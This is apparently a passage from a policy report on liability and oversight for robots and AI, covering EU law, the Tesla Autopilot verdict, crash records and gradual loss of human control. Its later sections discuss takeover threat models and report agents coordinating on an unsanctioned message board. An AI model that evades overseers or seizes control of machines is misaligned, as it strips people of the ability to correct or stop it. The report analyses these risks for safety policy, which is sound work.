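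The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and doesn't require proof of fault. If a grocery robot knocks over a pedestrian and breaks her wrist, she has to show that the robot was defective and that the defect caused her injury, but not which engineer made a mistake. If she presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the robot was defective, though the manufacturer can try to rebut this. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court can also presume it once she shows that it is likely.

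The directive addresses the learning machines that worried Matthias. When courts judge whether a product is defective, they must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after the sale. A manufacturer also can't escape liability by arguing that a defect appeared after the sale if the defect came from software or an update under its control. But most countries will let a manufacturer defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The directive covers death, injury and certain damage to property and data, so it would not compensate Matthias's executive for missing his meeting.

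The Machinery Regulation and the AI Act aim to prevent harm, but neither by itself compensates victims. The Machinery Regulation covers machines such as warehouse robots, and requires autonomous mobile machinery to have a supervisory function that lets a person receive information from the machine and stop it remotely. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, disregard its output, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias. Training in AI didn't stop the doctors in the Pakistani trial from following bad advice, so awareness alone may not help much.

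The EU delayed these high-risk duties in July 2026. The earlier date applies to uses the act lists, such as certain systems in critical infrastructure, and the later one applies to AI in regulated products. Article 14 largely does not apply to road vehicles, because the EU regulates them through vehicle approval.

### The Benavides verdict

A Florida case shows how a jury can divide responsibility between a driver and a manufacturer. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot switched on. Autopilot was a level 2 system, so McGee had to watch the road. He dropped his phone and reached for it with his foot on the accelerator. The car ran through a T-junction at about 60 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

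McGee admitted fault and settled separately. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had designed Autopilot for limited-access highways but let drivers use it elsewhere, had monitored drivers' attention poorly and had exaggerated what the system could do. Tesla answered that McGee alone had caused the crash, because pressing the accelerator overrode the car's speed control.

On 1 August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, made up of about $43 million as its share of the $129 million or so in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

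The jury held McGee mainly responsible for failing to watch the road, but it also held Tesla responsible for the conditions in which he did so, so it didn't treat him as a moral crumple zone. To reach that result, the jurors only had to judge the company's design and warnings, not work out why Autopilot's software made each decision.

One verdict is limited evidence of what other courts will do, because a jury's verdict doesn't bind them, and two California juries found for Tesla in Autopilot cases in 2023. Autopilot also required a driver, whereas a robotaxi would have no driver to bear two-thirds of the responsibility for a crash, as McGee did. A jury could still assign part of the responsibility to other road users.

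### What an investigator needs

The parties in the Benavides case disputed the evidence about the crash. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that the car had sent crash data to Tesla within minutes, but Tesla later said it couldn't find the data. An expert working for the victims recovered it from the car's computer. A victim with less money or a more badly damaged car might not have had this evidence.

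*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) distinguishes epistemic gaps, which concern knowledge, from mismatches in control. Missing records can create a practical epistemic problem, in which someone may well be responsible but nobody outside the company can establish who. The table lists the records that would help, with examples of rules that cover them.

| Record | What it can establish | Example of a rule |
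|---|---|---|
| Times when the automation switched on, off or asked for help | Who was driving | UN Regulation 157 requires this for approved automated lane-keeping systems |
| Sensor data and the robot's decisions | What the robot detected and how it responded | California requires sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision, kept for three years |
| Software version | Whether other robots had the same fault | The Machinery Regulation requires a log of safety-software versions for five years after each upload |
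| Messages between robots | Which robot had the right of way or accepted the task | None of the laws compared above names these messages |
| Assistants' replies | What the assistant saw, answered and when | None of the laws compared above names these replies |

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and providers must normally keep the logs they control for at least six months. These logs may include messages or replies, depending on the system. In the United States, NHTSA's crash-report form has a field for the version of the driving system, but companies can ask the agency to keep the answer confidential.

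A complete record matters more than a large one. For the Austin case, an investigator would need the exact pictures the assistant saw, the wording of the question, the delay, the answer and the weight the software gave it. A log showing only the answer "No" would suggest that only the assistant was at fault, but if the stop arms were outside the picture, the person who designed the screen may be more responsible.

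Messages between robots also need accurate timestamps. Suppose one robot requests a doorway at 10:04:10 and another at 10:04:11. If their clocks differ by two seconds, an investigator could conclude that the wrong robot went first. A few seconds also mattered to the order of events at Überlingen.

An investigator who has the saved inputs and the exact software version can rerun the decision, changing one detail at a time. If the simulated car waits when the assistant answers "Yes" but drives on when the answer is "No", the answer changed the decision. If it drives on either way, blaming the assistant makes little sense. This partly answers Matthias's concern that nobody can read the knowledge stored in a neural network, because an investigator can find out what changed the network's decision without interpreting its weights. A rerun is less reliable if the software includes random steps or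 the log is missing some sensor data.

Manufacturers can delete some records of a robot's decisions while victims still have time to sue. The Machinery Regulation requires certain self-learning machines to keep data on their safety decisions for one year, and only so that authorities can check compliance. Under the Product Liability Directive, a victim generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable. A pedestrian who sues after 18 months could find that the manufacturer has lawfully deleted the decision data. A court must presume a defect when a manufacturer refuses to disclose evidence, but the directive doesn't specify whether it should do the same when the evidence was lawfully deleted. Lawmakers could avoid the problem by requiring companies to keep all records of any incident that causes an injury until the time for suing has passed.

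## Whether gradual delegation could end human control

A court can order the maker of a defective robot to pay, and a regulator can withdraw its permit. Withdrawing the permit works only if people can manage without the robot in the meantime. Some researchers fear that robots and other AI systems could take over so much work that people would lose that option without ever deciding to give it up.

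### The argument in steps

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, set out the argument at length for AI in general. They hold that economies and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI replaces people in those roles, institutions have less reason to look after them. Applied to robots, the argument has five steps:

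1. Each transfer of a decision to a robot benefits whoever makes the transfer.
2. Competitors who keep people in the loop are slower and dearer, so they either follow or lose business.
3. Skills and staff for manual operation disappear, because few companies pay people who rarely have anything to do.
4. Going back becomes too costly.
5. People keep formal authority, such as the right to cancel a permit, but can't use it in practice.

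Gradual delegation could end human control even if no machine malfunctions or is hostile. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, involving many agents and no single defining event.

Suppose one grocery-robot company employs an operator for every 5 robots and a rival employs one for every 50. Operators cost $30 an hour, and each robot makes two deliveries an hour. Supervision costs the first company $3 a delivery and the rival 30 cents. If having fewer operators causes the rival one extra accident per 100,000 deliveries, it still spends less overall unless each extra accident costs it more than $270,000.

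The competitive pressure therefore depends on the law. Courts can make the rival pay for the harm, and a regulator can require both companies to employ the same number of operators. Kulveit and colleagues expect such rules to be mostly stopgaps. The more a rule costs companies, the more they gain by evading it, and countries without the rule may pull ahead economically.

They also argue that skills can decline before a machine can do the work. A young person who expects driverless lorries may not train as a driver, and a haulage company may not pay for the training. The resulting shortage of drivers then becomes another reason to buy driverless lorries.

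### Earlier versions

Norbert Wiener warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that people might not know when to turn a fast machine off until it was too late. Wiener, a mathematician, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. Its owner could stop it at any time, but he might go bankrupt with a warehouse full of unsold bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

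A later version of the argument concerned dependence on machines. In Wired (2000), the computer scientist Bill Joy quoted a passage from the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber. It predicted that people would hand decisions to machines because the machines got better results. Eventually society would be too complex for people to run, and turning the machines off "would amount to suicide". Joy condemned Kaczynski's crimes but thought his argument deserved an answer.

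Kulveit and colleagues also cite two newer versions. Paul Christiano suggested in 2019 that machine learning would make people better at getting what they can measure, and that what they can't measure would suffer as a result. A delivery company can easily measure minutes per order, but not whether a pavement is still pleasant to walk on. In 2023 Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell described a "production web" of automated companies that prefer to trade with one another because those deals close faster. The web could eventually sustain itself and have no commercial reason to protect people. It would need robots in its mines, factories and lorries as well as software.

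### Deliberate seizure is a different scenario

In a deliberate seizure, a misaligned AI system (one whose goals conflict with those of the people responsible for it) takes control of robots.

| | Gradual delegation | Deliberate seizure |
|---|---|---|
| What it requires | Many separate decisions to delegate, lasting competition and no affordable way back | Conflicting goals, the ability to get around human overseers and access to many machines |
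| What software could do without robots | Take over office work and planning, while people still do the physical work | Persuade, pay or trick people into acting for it |
| What robots add | Physical work and policing without people who might strike or refuse orders | Physical force, and eventually upkeep, without human help |
| Most direct safeguard | Rules that bind all competitors, and a working manual fallback | Secure control of updates and commands, and tests for misaligned goals |

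Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI could defeat all of us combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, that even AI systems about as capable as people could win a conflict with humanity if they coordinated and had greater numbers and more resources. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that software agents, rather than robots, coordinated on an unsanctioned message board during testing in July 2026.

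Coefficient Giving's *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics*, a research note from a funder of AI safety work, explains that robots would matter because the most dangerous physical actions now need several people to cooperate, and any of them might refuse. An army of robots that could also maintain itself wouldn't face that obstacle.

Kulveit and colleagues point out that soldiers and police can disobey a government, which limits how badly it can treat the population. Replacing them with robots would remove this check in the gradual scenario too. A small group could then keep full control of the robots while everyone else lost control of them. Gradual delegation also makes a seizure of power easier, because whoever controls the robots' software can command more of them.

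### What the robot counts measure

About 5 million industrial robots operated in factories in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier and over twice as many as seven years before. These figures come from *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body. Factories installed more than 600,000 robots in 2025, up 11%, and IFR forecasts 806,000 installations in 2029.

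Most of these robots are poor evidence that people are handing over decisions. IFR's definition requires an automatically controlled, reprogrammable machine that moves along at least three axes, and a welding arm that repeats one fixed path qualifies. About 59% of the new robots handle materials or tend other machines and 16% weld or solder, according to Yeni Şafak's *Global industrial robot stock crosses 5 million mark*.

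The growth was also uneven. China installed 354,000 robots, 20% more than in 2024. Subtracting China from the world totals leaves about 249,000 installations elsewhere, almost the same as the year before. If competition were forcing every country to automate, installations outside China should have risen too. But one year is a short test, and carmakers' orders vary a lot.

Shipments of professional service robots are more relevant because many of these machines move among people. The International Federation of Robotics (2026) reported that shipments rose by 24% to almost 250,000 in 2025, including 117,000 robots for transport and logistics. Even these data don't include which decisions the robots make alone.

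Humanoids are still rare. IFR counted about 7,000 sold for industrial and professional use in 2025, according to the Bulgarian news site Taralej, and some of those were used only to collect training data. Carmakers testing humanoids usually have fewer than ten. Bank of America forecasts about 90,000 deliveries in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030. Those forecasts may cover more types of buyer than IFR's count, so the increase they imply is uncertain.

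### Robots' dependence on people

The IFR figures also show roughly how quickly robots need replacing. Factories installed about 603,000 robots in 2025, but the world's stock grew by only about 420,000, so roughly 180,000 older robots dropped out of the count. If people stopped making robots, the stock would start to shrink immediately.

Robots also need electricity, spare parts and repairs. Waymo began recalling cars during the San Francisco power cut because its own facilities had lost power. In a debate with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee gives the hypothetical example of a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week, which wouldn't be worth using however well it worked until then (Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*). If each repair took a technician four hours, a million such robots would keep 100,000 technicians busy full time.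 If the motor lasted a year, about 1,900 would be enough.

Cotra uses the term "self-sufficient AI" for AI that no longer depends on people. It would run its own mines, power plants, chip factories and robots, and could keep growing even if every human died. She thinks such AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years.

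Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about what holds robots back. Cotra thinks it is mostly their software, which is improving quickly. Lee points to their hands, durability and repair costs, and to knowledge that nobody has written down. He says that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, even with the machines and textbooks intact. Cotra replies that companies would profit from training AI to do that work. Both forecasts are personal judgements, and there is no trend in robot self-repair that could settle the disagreement.

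For now, robots' dependence on people for maintenance is strong evidence against a lasting robot takeover. As Coefficient Giving notes, an AI system that harmed the people who maintain it would undermine its own survival. But far fewer robots than a lasting takeover would require could still do great damage in a short attack.

Robots' dependence on people is weaker protection against gradual loss of control, because people can maintain machines without directing them. Cotra and Lee discuss a society in which an AI makes the high-level decisions and people wearing cameras and earpieces carry out the physical work. Lee thinks this would be possible at least a decade before robots could do everything people do, but he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. They would have some power to refuse, since Lee estimates the system would need tens of millions of them. That power would shrink as robots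 became more reliable and needed fewer repairs.

### When people took decisions back

Companies have reversed delegation when it didn't work well. In 2016 Mercedes-Benz replaced some robots with people at its Sindelfingen plant because people could adapt more quickly to customised cars. In 2018 Tesla removed a complicated network of conveyor belts that had slowed production, and Elon Musk admitted that "excessive automation" had been a mistake.

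Safety concerns have also led to reversals of delegation. Uber put a second person back in its test cars after the Tempe crash. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits in 2023 and barred driverless Waymo cars from freeways in November 2026. California's actions show that regulators can still overrule a large robotics company.

These reversals were manageable because alternatives still existed. Waymo's passengers could use city streets or take an ordinary taxi. Based on Waymo's figures from February, it would take roughly 6,700 full-time human drivers to do its cars' work, while its remote assistants do the equivalent of about 290 full-time jobs. The San Francisco area could probably find its share of those drivers today, but it might struggle if most people who drive for a living had stopped.

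The safety reversals also followed visible failures by particular companies. A slow loss of skills and staff might never produce an event that prompts a regulator to act. Armies face a further obstacle, because a state that restores human approval can't be sure its rivals will do the same.

Lost skills can return if someone still teaches them. The US Naval Academy dropped its course on navigating by the stars in the late 1990s and brought it back in 2015, partly because of concern about attacks on satellite navigation. The studies of skill loss in pilots and doctors don't show that the loss is permanent.

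### Objections

Delegation happens piece by piece. A company that lets robots choose their own routes can still require a person to approve road crossings. If it drops that requirement, it can restore it later without rebuilding the whole system. This makes individual mistakes easier to correct, but nobody may be keeping track of how much control people have handed over in total.

People also still set the goals. Customers order the groceries, passengers choose their destinations, and scientists decide what Perseverance studies on Mars. A world run by machines would be different, so the argument that people could gradually lose control is weakest here. But Wiener's factory owner also set the goal and still lost control of the result.

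Physical deployment is also slow. Lee visited Starship's delivery robots six years before the debate and expected them to be everywhere soon. The company has since grown a lot, but its robots are still uncommon. He expects that going from a working humanoid prototype to 100 million or more affordable, repairable robots will take 10 to 20 years. According to Coefficient Giving, the main shortage is training data. More robots at work would produce more of it, so the pace could increase.

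Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more broadly that scenarios of gradual decline include feedback that worsens the decline but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as protest, political conflict and changes in public opinion. He expects fear of advanced AI to cause major upheaval, possibly before the technology arrives.

California's freeway order is a small example of the feedback Jedlička has in mind. But Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, and they argue that companies enriched by AI would use their money to influence the governments and public opinion that might restrain them. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect opposition, but he doesn't show that it would succeed.

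### Observations that would count for or against

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence directly, for example by tracking the share of major company decisions that AI systems make. For robots, more specific observations could test each step.

| What to observe | Would support the argument | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Manual fallback | It exists only in a written plan | Companies staff it and rehearse it regularly |
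| Competition | Companies with more human oversight keep losing business | They keep their customers, or rules hold everyone to the same standard |
| Reversals | Regulators exempt fleets because a city can't do without them | They still restrict fleets that carry much of a city's traffic |
| Human overrides | People approve nearly everything, including planted errors | They catch planted errors, and the robots comply |
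| Upkeep | Human repair hours per robot fall towards zero | Robots still need many skilled people |
| Goals | Software places most of the orders that robots carry out | People place them and can cancel them |

A company's ability to run its robots manually would be especially informative to measure, because it could decline for years before anyone needed it. A regulator could test it by telling the company, without warning, to run a tenth of its service under direct human control for a day. The regulator could record how long the company took to start, how many jobs it completed and how many errors its staff made. If those results got worse each year while the fleet grew, people would be losing the ability to take over, even if every stop button still worked.
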